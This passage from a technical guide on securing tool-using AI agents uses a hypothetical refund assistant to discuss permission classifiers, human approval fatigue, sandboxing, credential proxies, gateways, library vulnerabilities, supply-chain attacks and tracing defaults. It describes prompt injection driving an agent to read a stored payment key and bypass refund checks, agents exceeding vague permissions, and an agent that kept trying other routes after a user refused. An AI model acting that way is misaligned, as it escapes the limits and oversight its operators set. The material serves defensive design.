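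In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The 17% figure is imprecise because the set is so small. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar result from the AmPermBench benchmark, where automated permission systems missed some escalations after deliberately ambiguous prompts.

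The classifier relies on user messages, so its decision can depend on how the shop's agent receives the ticket. If the program passes the ticket to the agent as a user message, the customer's claim that a manager has approved the refunds looks like evidence of permission. If the agent fetches the ticket with `read_ticket`, the classifier does not receive the claim, but it also lacks the information to judge whether the refund is justified. The shop should therefore keep the 200-euro ceiling in code and use a classifier only as an additional check, if at all.

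### How reliably do people review requests?

A person can investigate questions that neither a rule nor a classifier can settle, such as whether the kettle is really broken. But people often approve requests without examining them closely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was studying. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, whereas the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

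Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were also not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in real projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period.

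Some of the rise may be justified, because the agents' code may have improved, but the study did not measure its quality. Reviewing a pull request also takes more time and thought than answering a permission prompt. The study therefore supports the fatigue explanation only indirectly.

Fatigue can also lead people to switch reviews off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The study covers only reports of damage, so it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval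 does no harm.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts with 80 volunteers and found that better prompts help. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows what is in the file can see the violation.

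| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

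Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% credible interval that includes no effect, from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than employees normally see, and reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may be less alert. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

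### Narrower tools and fewer requests

One reply to this evidence is that much of the fatigue comes from badly designed tools. If code has already ruled out most harmful calls, people need to review only the few that remain.

Suppose the shop handles 300 tickets a day. Each leads to an email, and 60 lead to refunds, four of them above 100 euros. Requiring approval for every email and refund would produce 360 requests a day. If the code sends emails only to the address on the order and refunds only to the original card, the shop could require approval just for refunds above 100 euros, leaving the employee four requests a day to review. OpenAI's approval rules and LangChain's conditions can both depend on the refund amount.

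None of these studies compares broad tools with narrow ones. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment supports the reply, and so do the company's usage figures. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests they consider larger and rarer decisions more carefully.

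Fewer requests alone would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Each of the shop's four daily requests should also show the amount, the original order, any earlier refunds and the evidence for the complaint.

A refusal also needs to last. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. In OpenAI's SDK, an employee can reject a tool for the rest of the run, but the assistant could try again when the customer replies the next day. To prevent that, the shop would also have to record the refusal with the order and check for it inside `issue_refund`.

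## Which protections can be enforced outside the agent's code?

The checks in `issue_refund` protect the shop only if the refund assistant has no other way to pay. Suppose the builder left the SDK's built-in shell on and stored the payment provider's key in the program's environment. A prompt injection could then lead the model to run a script that reads the key and contacts the payment provider directly. The script never calls `issue_refund`, so it avoids the 200-euro ceiling and the approval gate.

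Permission rules inside the SDK have the same weakness, because a script can still change files in a folder that a deny rule protects. For firmer enforcement, Anthropic refers builders to the operating system, which checks every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it.

### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on a machine. Some sandboxes share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while others put a separate layer or a second kernel in between. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates four options:

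| Option | Kernel | Isolation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime (operating-system restrictions) | Host's | Good | Very low |
| Container | Host's | Depends on setup | Low |
| gVisor | Host's, behind a layer that handles most requests itself | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. The program's requests still go straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let malicious code escape the container.

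How much stronger isolation slows an agent depends on the agent's work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which is negligible beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. It also reports that sequential file reads became 20 to 40% slower. Anthropic reports slowdowns of up to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. The refund assistant mostly waits for the model and remote systems, so its slowdown should resemble that of the healthcare agents.

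Sandboxing is harder for agents that run many tiny scripts. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that the overhead of a container or small virtual machine can be disproportionate for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. It presents a lighter sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on isolating coding agents on Macs, reports that most coding-agent users use no sandbox at all, though it describes the evidence as anecdotal.

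In all four of Anthropic's options, the agent's program runs inside the boundary, along with everything else the builder has put there. A container would protect other programs on the shop's server, but a script inside the container could still read a payment key stored there.

### File and network limits

The shop could start the refund assistant with this command, adapted from Anthropic's example:

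```
docker run \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,size=100m \
  --network none \
  --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 \
  --memory 2g --pids-limit 100 \
  -v /var/run/proxy.sock:/var/run/proxy.sock:ro \
  refund-assistant
```

The container's files are read-only, apart from a temporary folder that disappears when the container stops. The program has no network connection or administrator privileges, and its memory and number of processes are limited. The `-v` line connects the program to a proxy on the host that forwards permitted requests.

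The command shares none of the server's folders with the assistant. An agent that analyses files needs some access, and Anthropic recommends sharing only the necessary folders, read-only where possible. Even read-only access can expose credentials, because project folders often contain `.env` files with keys. If the agent has to change files, an overlay filesystem can keep its edits separate until somebody accepts or discards them.

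The proxy allows connections only to listed destinations. For the refund assistant, these would be the model API, the order database, the payment provider and the email service. A script could not send customer data directly to an attacker's server, but it could still send data through an allowed service. The email service delivers to any address, so the shop has to restrict recipients elsewhere.

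An allowlist of hosts also can't distinguish between looking up a payment and refunding it if both requests go to the same host. *Sandlock* points out that common sandboxing tools have no built-in rules for the type of web request or the path within a site. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks only the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic. The container must then trust the proxy's certificate, which adds administrative work.

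Setting a proxy address without blocking direct network access is less reliable because some software ignores the setting, including Node.js's `fetch()` by default. Requests from such software fail in a container with no network, but bypass the proxy in one with ordinary internet access.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A proxy can also hold the agent's credentials. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a version for the company's managed platform. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, which the platform replaces with the real secret when a request leaves for a host that the builder has approved. Docker's agent sandboxes use a similar placeholder.

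The method doesn't work for a program that uses the key to calculate a signature. The program has only the placeholder, so the signature will be invalid. The method also doesn't hide a temporary token that a program gets in exchange for the stored secret, because that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises builders to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

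A credential proxy prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If the proxy adds the payment key to every request for the payment provider, a script in the shop's container can still order a refund of 4,000 euros. The shop can prevent this by moving the `issue_refund` code and the key into a small service outside the container. The assistant's tool would send only the order number and amount to this service, and the proxy would allow requests to the service instead of to the payment provider. A script could call the service too, but the service would apply the same checks to the script's requests.

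For this to work, the service must read the customer's identity from a token signed by the login system, because a script could otherwise supply any name. The service must also verify approvals itself. If only the SDK asks an employee to approve refunds above 100 euros, a script can skip the approval by calling the service directly.

### Shared keys, service accounts and delegated access

The last layer outside the agent's code is access rules in the systems the agent calls. If the order database gives the assistant's account read-only access, the assistant cannot change an order, whatever the model outputs. The protection these rules provide depends on the identity the agent uses.

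A shared API key doesn't show which program is using it. An agent can instead have its own service account, with its own permissions. With delegated access, the agent acts for a logged-in user, and the system it calls applies that user's permissions. In an on-behalf-of exchange, the agent trades the user's login token for a new one that identifies both the user and the agent.

The following table assumes that an attacker has tricked the refund assistant into running its own scripts, so only the credential's permissions limit what it can do. It also assumes that the payment provider can cap refunds for each account.

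| Credential | What the misled assistant can do | Whom the called system can record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API key with full access | Read every order, refund any payment of any size and use the key's other functions, such as paying suppliers | Only the key |
| The assistant's own service account | Read every order and refund any payment up to the cap | The assistant |
| On-behalf-of access for a customer | Read that customer's orders, but pay no refunds, because customers may not refund themselves | The customer and the assistant |
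| On-behalf-of access for an employee | Read and refund whatever that employee may | The employee and the assistant |

Google considers a service account suitable when all users have the same level of access. The shop's customers have different access because each may see only their own orders. Using a service account for them would risk what Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* calls a confused deputy attack, in which a user tricks an agent into doing something the user has no right to do.

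The shop could use customer access for `find_order` and a service account for `issue_refund`. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* describes a customer service agent that mixes methods in a similar way. The shop's setup works only if customers log in before they open a ticket, because a ticket that arrives by email has no login token to exchange.

Letting an agent act on an employee's behalf offers less protection because the agent gains that person's wider rights. Google warns that the fixed permission sets available for delegation are often broader than the agent needs. For coding agents, AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends giving each MCP server its own narrowly scoped credential instead of the developer's.

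AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how a database can enforce delegated access. In the example, sales and finance staff share one agent:

1. An employee logs in and receives a signed token that names their department.
2. The agent exchanges the token for database credentials that last 15 minutes and include the department.
3. The database returns only records filed under that department.

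The agent's own account has no access to the table, so an injected instruction cannot make it read the other department's records. The same agent's document search has weaker protection. The search service's access rules cannot enforce the department filter, so the agent's code has to add it to each search. For stricter separation, AWS suggests a separate document collection for each department.

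### What managed services take over

Large suppliers now sell many of these layers ready-made. Microsoft's hosted agents run the builder's own code. According to Microsoft (2026), each session gets a sandbox with virtual-machine isolation, and each agent gets its own identity. Anthropic's managed platform starts a fresh container for each session. In limited network mode, the container can reach only the outside hosts that the builder allows.

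Builders can undo some of this protection with a single setting. In Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, the option that lets an agent install packages also allows access to GitHub and other code-hosting sites, where an agent could send data. Shell commands on the platform run without approval by default. Anthropic tells builders to use network settings and permission policies, and states that "Model behavior is not a security control".

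Gateways check calls between agents and tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the March release of Amazon's rule system for these checks. The gateway refuses every tool call that no rule permits. The list of tools it gives the agent also omits any that the rules would always refuse, so the model isn't told they exist.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of one rule that permits refunds below $500 and another that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Software can analyse these rules mathematically to find mistakes, such as a condition that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.

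The analysis cannot show whether the facts in a call are true. The 90-day rule takes the order date from the tool's arguments, which the model chooses. If a misled model gave a recent date for an old order, the gateway would allow the call, and the refund would go through unless the tool checked the date against the order record. The amount is safer to check at the gateway because the tool pays the same amount the rule checked.

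Newer rules can depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes conditions that require a prior approval, limit the number of calls or keep a running total under a budget. These would stop the assistant from splitting one large refund into many small ones, but they apply only within one session. If every ticket starts a new session, a customer who opens five tickets gets five budgets. To prevent this, the shop needs to keep a total per customer in its own records.

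| Service | What the supplier provides | What stays with the builder or operator |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | Hosting, storage and exchange of credentials, and rule checks at the gateway | The agent's code, the rules, and routing tool calls through the gateway |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | An identity for each agent, and a gateway that blocks destinations without a permission | Granting permissions, and removing them when an agent is deleted |
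| Microsoft Foundry hosted agents | Sandboxes, identities, scaling and saved sessions | The agent's code and its permissions in each connected system |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | The agent loop, containers, network limits and credential vaults | The allowed hosts, approval settings and custom functions |

Permissions need upkeep on any of these platforms. According to Google Cloud, deleting an agent on its platform leaves the agent's permissions behind as inactive entries, and a replacement gets a new identity and needs new permissions even if its code is identical. In Microsoft's Foundry, agents under development share one identity within a project. Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks* warns that a published agent receives its own identity but none of the shared identity's permissions. Somebody has to grant them again for each database and storage account, and can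 then leave out any the agent does not need.

### Central rules or checks in each tool?

AWS accepts that checks in tool code are more robust than instructions to the model, but argues that they become hard to audit when they are spread across many tools. With a gateway, a security team can read all the rules in one place and change them without editing any agent's code. AWS sells such a gateway, but the argument is sound for an organisation with dozens of agents. If five teams each write a refund tool, one of them may well forget to limit the refund amount.

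A gateway can only check the traffic that passes through it. If `issue_refund` is an ordinary Python function inside the agent's program, the call never reaches the gateway. The agent can also bypass the gateway's rules if it holds the payment key and can connect to the payment provider directly. Central rules therefore depend on the network and credential limits described above.

Coverage also varies between products. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* lists two supported environments for running agents, both Google's own, so the shop would have to move its assistant off the company server to use the gateway. The gateway's access rules can use the details of a request only for MCP traffic. If the assistant called a payment provider's web interface directly, the rules could allow or block the destination but not set a maximum amount.

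*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs limits covering which tools it can see, whether a step requires a particular tool, the arguments it sends, the data it gets back and the authority it passes to other agents. The paper finds no agreed way to evaluate such limits. It recommends measuring how many attacks they prevent, how often they block legitimate work, how much they burden users and how much delay they add.

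*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that narrow permissions are hard to write for general-purpose agents. Unlike a conventional program, which has a stated function, a language model can perform many, so nobody can list in advance which permissions it will need. Permissions are easier to write for the refund assistant because it has one job and four tools. With only one agent, the shop would gain more from switching off the shell, moving the payment key into a separate refund service and closing the network than from buying a gateway.

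None of these layers can check whether a refund is justified. Google calls identities and network perimeters coarse controls and also recommends checks on individual tools. If a customer falsely reports a broken kettle and requests a refund of 40 euros to the original card for their own recent order, every outside layer described here would allow it. To catch the false claim, the refund service would have to check the warehouse records for a returned kettle, or send the case to an employee who can ask for a photograph.

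## What happens when the flaw is in the library itself?

The checks described so far work only if the library behaves as documented. A library runs inside the agent's program, with the agent's permissions and access to its files and keys, so a flaw in the library can defeat a correct configuration.

Public vulnerability reports mix library flaws with unsafe features that work as documented and with mistakes by the builder. Different people have to fix each kind of problem.

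LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to documents and databases, once had a flaw (CVE-2024-11958) in a component for searching a DuckDB database. The component inserted the search text directly into a database command, so an attacker could use a query to take over the server. The library's maintainers have to fix such a flaw, and each builder then has to install the new version.

Another LlamaIndex component asks a model to translate a user's question into a database command, then runs it. If a user asks it to delete a table, it may do so (CVE-2024-23751). In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues quote a maintainer's reply: "It's the developers role to use this feature safely and understand the risks". The maintainers could restrict such a feature or leave it off by default, but they can't make it harmless while it runs any command the model writes. The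 builder can avoid the feature or give it a database account that can only read permitted tables.

If the shop's developers put `issue_refund` on the list of tools that run without approval, they have to change the list themselves, because no library update will fix it.

People disagree about when an unsafe feature counts as a flaw. A maintainer of Langflow, a tool for building agents, declined to secure a component that runs Python code. The maintainer argued that attackers can escape a sandbox in too many ways and that administrators must not let clients run code. An unsafe feature can therefore have a CVE number but no corrected version, and a team that waits for an update will stay exposed.

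### Early cases in LangChain

Two vulnerabilities from 2023 show how hard it is to make an unsafe feature safe afterwards. CVE-2023-29374 affected LangChain up to version 0.0.131. LangChain's component for maths questions asked a model to write Python code and then ran it, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run any code on the builder's machine. CVE-2023-36258 affected PALChain, a similar component for logic and arithmetic.

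Shen and colleagues trace the attempts to fix PALChain. LangChain added a filter that blocked imports and certain dangerous functions. Researchers bypassed it with a function it had missed, which led to a second advisory, CVE-2023-44467. LangChain blocked that function too, and researchers got around the filter again by using Python's ability to inspect its own objects. A LangChain developer eventually acknowledged that a filter listing forbidden code could never guarantee safety.

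LangChain also moved the component into a separate package for experimental code. That warns builders about the risk, but anyone who installs the package still gets the component. The refund assistant does not need a feature like this, because `issue_refund` calculates the remaining amount in ordinary code. An agent that has to run code written by a model needs a sandbox that holds no valuable keys.

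### Two advisories from 2025

LangChain published two important advisories in late 2025, both about loading stored data:

| Package | Affected versions | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| `langgraph-checkpoint` (CVE-2025-64439) | Before 3.0 | High | Loading a malicious saved state could run an attacker's code |
| `langchain-core` (CVE-2025-68664) | Before 0.3.81, and 1.x versions before 1.2.5 | Critical (9.3 out of 10) | Loading saved data could turn an attacker's text into a trusted object and expose secrets |

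The `langchain-core` package marks its own saved objects with a special key. The affected versions did not escape that key when it appeared in ordinary data, which could include a model's reply. An attacker could use prompt injection to plant a false object, which the program would save and later load as genuine, even if the session store was encrypted.

### How common are such flaws, and do the fixes work?

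*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of stored data (22), all long-established problems. The study found no new kind of coding error specific to language models, so ordinary code review and testing remain useful.

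According to the study's counts by package registry, about 65% of the advisories were high or critical in severity, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected them. The keyword search also brought in some unrelated software. The researchers reviewed the 133 affected packages and judged that 33, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models.

Two researchers then classified a random sample of 100 advisories by type of risk, allowing more than one label for each. They assigned 44 to supply chain risk, 20 to excessive agency (too much freedom or permission for the model) and 18 to prompt injection. Supply chain risk is bound to be common in a collection of library advisories because the category includes ordinary flaws in any component that other programs install, not just malicious packages.

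In a study presented in 2025, Shen and colleagues examined what happened after people reported a flaw. They gathered 221 vulnerabilities from the 50 agent projects with the most stars on GitHub, including libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. Their sources were the CVE database, the projects' advisories and GitHub issues. The average severity was 7.89 out of 10. The most common cause, with 52 cases, was passing the model's output to a tool without proper checks.

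| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Attackers can no longer exploit it | 104 |
| Safe only if the user configures the software correctly | 12 |
| Developers attempted a fix, but attackers can still exploit it | 43 |
| No fix | 62 |

When developers did act, they were often quick, taking a median of 11 days, but 43 of their 159 attempted fixes failed. Of those failures, 24 involved incomplete filters like PALChain's, and 17 only added a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. A builder should therefore check what a fix changes before assuming the flaw is gone.

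These figures come from popular projects, which attract more security researchers than small ones. A little-known library may have no advisories only because nobody has looked for flaws.

### Malicious releases of genuine packages

An attacker who can publish a new version of a library doesn't need to find a flaw in it. In 2026, attackers published new versions of several agent libraries.

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many model suppliers, and some agent frameworks install it automatically. On March 24, an attacker published two LiteLLM releases that stole cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, counts more than 119,000 downloads of these releases. Many of the downloads probably came from automated builds, so the number of affected organisations is likely much smaller.

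LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until it blocked the package.

The LiteLLM team believes the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its build system used. The team had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and it kept long-lived publishing credentials where any build step could read them.

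In May, a self-spreading program published malicious versions of Mistral's SDKs, which give programs access to the company's models. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device and rated it high in severity. The malicious JavaScript packages did not work because a file was missing, but the Python package stole credentials. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* reports that the same campaign hit version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI, a library that checks a model's inputs and outputs.

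In June, an attacker took over a maintainer's account at Mastra, a JavaScript agent framework, and published new versions of more than 140 packages. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean state group. In the main `mastra` package, the attacker's only change was a new dependency called `easy-day-js`, which imitated a popular date library. A developer who reviewed Mastra's source code on GitHub would have seen nothing unusual, because the change appeared only in the published package.

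| Package | Malicious versions | When the code ran | Time available | Unaffected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | On installation | 2 hours 32 minutes | Up to 1.82.6, and 1.83.0 |
| Mistral's Python SDK | 2.4.6 | When a program on Linux loaded it | About 3 hours | Earlier versions |
| Mastra's main package | 1.13.1 | On installation | From 01:20 UTC on June 17; Microsoft gives no end time | Up to 1.13.0 |

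The Mastra incident also ended at different times for different packages. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* reports that npm, the JavaScript registry, removed the malicious versions of the best-known packages first, while some smaller packages could still install the harmful code.

The refund assistant's container would only partly protect against such a release. Its proxy would block the running assistant from connecting to the attacker's server. But developers usually install packages earlier, on a laptop or build server with open internet access, and those machines often hold more powerful keys than the agent does. Builders can tell npm not to run installation scripts, which would have stopped the Mastra attack. A similar restriction would not have stopped the Mistral attack, because the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package.

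Going back to an older version is not enough after such an incident. LiteLLM tells affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. The Mastra malware also set itself to restart at each login and could receive further commands, so any machine it infected needs cleaning.

A vulnerability scanner may miss these attacks. In a commentary on the Mastra incident, Voss points out that it had no CVE number because an account takeover is not a software defect. Scanners that relied on CVE numbers therefore had nothing to match, but one that used the open OSV advisory database could flag the malicious dependency.

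### Why is it hard to keep libraries up to date?

A team first has to know that it uses the affected package. The shop's developers may never have chosen LiteLLM, but a framework they installed could have brought it in as an indirect dependency. One agent can have many of these. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,575 agent projects on GitHub. Among the quarter with the most stars, 96% used two or more agent frameworks, each with its own dependencies.

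Copied code is even easier to miss. If a developer pastes a tool from a library's examples into the shop's own program, updating the library will not fix the copy, and a scanner that checks package names will not find it. Old copies of whole packages can also remain in container images and caches, which Mistral tells its users to search.

Installing the corrected version can then break the agent. Wang and colleagues linked 23.5% of the technical obstacles in developers' discussions to version dependencies. The researchers used a language model to summarise the discussions and covered only open-source projects, so the figure is a rough guide. Their examples are more informative:

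- AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents, changed so much between versions 0.2 and 0.4 that the two are incompatible.
- LangChain's move to a new version of Pydantic, a library for checking data, caused widespread build failures.
- CrewAI, another agent framework, requires particular versions of LiteLLM and Pydantic, which often conflict with the needs of other frameworks in the same program.

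Strict version requirements like CrewAI's involve a trade-off. A program that accepts only one exact version of LiteLLM will not pick up a malicious release by accident, but it also will not receive a security fix until somebody changes the requirement.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they did not specify an exact version and fetched the newest one. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and a checksum of every package, including indirect dependencies. The checksum reveals any change to the package's contents. The common command `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file because it records versions without checksums.

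PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore very recent releases. With uv, a Python package installer, the shop would need two lines:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"    # ignore releases less than three days old
```

A cooldown would have skipped the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral releases, since both disappeared within hours. But it also delays urgent fixes. A program that stayed on `langchain-core` 1.2.4 for three more days would keep a critical flaw whose details were already public. PyPI therefore advises combining cooldowns with vulnerability scanning. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, exempt security fixes from the cooldown by default.

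The shop should also test its approval gates after every update, partly because LangChain plans to make per-call mode the default in its approval middleware. A test that requests a refund and an email in the same turn would show whether the update changed which actions happen before an employee decides.

### A framework or a bare loop?

A bare API loop avoids much of this upkeep. If the shop's program called the model through ordinary web requests, neither the `langchain-core` flaw nor the Mastra attack could affect it. But many bare loops still use the model supplier's client library, which can also be compromised, as Mistral's Python package was.

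In exchange, the builder has to write the approval gates, limits and session storage that a framework would provide. Nobody outside the builder's organization will look for flaws in that code or publish an advisory about them. The most common error Shen and colleagues found was passing model output to a tool without proper checks, and it is just as easy to make in an agent loop written without a framework. Maintainers of some of the most popular agent projects made this error even though anyone could inspect their code.

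None of these studies compares the security of agents built in the two ways, so the choice depends on which features the agent needs. A loop takes only twenty lines of code, but an approval gate that can wait overnight is much harder to write. The program has to save the paused run safely, verify who approved the call, and avoid running the call twice after a restart. The refund assistant needs such a gate for large refunds, so an SDK with few dependencies and a lock file would suit it better than a bare loop. An agent that only read tickets and suggested a category for each would need neither approvals nor saved sessions, so a bare loop would leave the shop with less code to maintain.

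## What do the SDKs record by default, and who receives it?

The choice of library also affects what record an agent leaves. If the refund assistant pays a customer twice, the shop's developers will want to go through the run step by step. Depending on the SDK, they may find every message stored on the supplier's servers or no record at all.

Most kits record each run as a trace, which is made up of spans. A span is one timed step in the run, such as a model call or a tool call. Many kits produce traces through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that also covers logs and metrics (measurements such as token counts). Traces are mainly for debugging and, unlike audit logs, are not guaranteed to be complete or unaltered.

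### One refund, span by span

Suppose a customer returns a faulty kettle that cost 40 euros. The trace could look like this, with invented timings and a model called `model-x`:

```
invoke_agent refund-assistant      11.3 s
├── chat model-x                    2.1 s   (requests read_ticket)
├── execute_tool read_ticket        0.1 s
├── chat model-x                    1.8 s   (requests find_order)
├── execute_tool find_order         0.2 s
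├── chat model-x                    2.6 s   (requests issue_refund)
├── execute_tool issue_refund       0.9 s
├── chat model-x                    2.0 s   (requests send_email)
├── execute_tool send_email         0.3 s
└── chat model-x                    1.2 s   (final answer)
```

The `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run, each `chat` span covers one model call, and each `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. Every span contains the trace's ID, and every span except the top one also contains its parent span's ID, so a viewer can rebuild the tree.

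The names follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which also define the fields inside each span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes some fields compulsory and leaves message content out unless somebody opts in. These are the main fields:

| Field | Meaning | When a span should include it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of step, such as `chat` or `execute_tool` | Always |
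| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Model supplier, as far as the tracing code can tell | Always, for agent and model calls |
| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which agent ran, and in which version | When available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session to which the run belongs | When available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the program asked for | When available |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Amount of text the model read and wrote | Recommended |
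| `error.type` | Kind of error | If the step ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The conversation sent to the model, and its reply | Only after opting in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the model asked a tool to do, and what came back | Only after opting in |

A span's provider field may name OpenAI when another company's model generated the response, because many suppliers accept requests through OpenAI's client library.

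A trace without content can also leave unclear whether the shop paid. The `issue_refund` code shown earlier returns a refusal as ordinary text, such as "refused: above the 200-euro ceiling". Because the function finishes normally, the span contains no error and looks like that of a successful refund. Honeycomb, a monitoring service, advises builders to copy a failed tool's error status to the parent span, but that only helps if the tool reports an error. The shop's developers could add a field, such as `refund.outcome`, to distinguish refusals from refunds without recording anything the customer wrote.

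Traces become harder to read when several agents work together. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's hosted Agents API, includes a recorded turn in which a main agent started two subagents. The turn lasted 1 minute 37 seconds and produced 3 agent spans, 11 model spans and 10 tool spans. The subagents' spans overlap, so their durations do not add up to the length of the turn. The result panel for one MCP tool call is empty because OpenAI stores the response with the call itself, so an investigator who checked only that panel could conclude that the tool had returned nothing.

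### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", which means that names and fields can change. They gained new features in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. Version 1.41, from May 2026, was the last to include them in OpenTelemetry's main set of conventions. In June the project moved them to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the old pages no longer receive updates. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

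Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but the sample output in Microsoft's *Observability* still uses the old name. OpenTelemetry tells existing tracing libraries to keep their old format by default and to offer the newer one through the setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. An organisation can therefore have both formats in the same database, which affects anyone who searches traces from several agents.

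The Claude Agent SDK uses its own names, such as `claude_code.llm_request` and `claude_code.tool`, so a search for `execute_tool issue_refund` across all the shop's agents would miss any that ran on this SDK. The kits share a transport format, so builders can still send all these traces to one place, but they have to translate the field names.

### Defaults in the common kits

In the table below, "content" means prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results. The entries are based on 2026 documentation, except the LangChain row, which describes 2025 releases.

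| Kit | On by default | Destination | Content included | How to redirect | How to disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | OpenAI | Yes | Replace the trace processor | Set `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1` |
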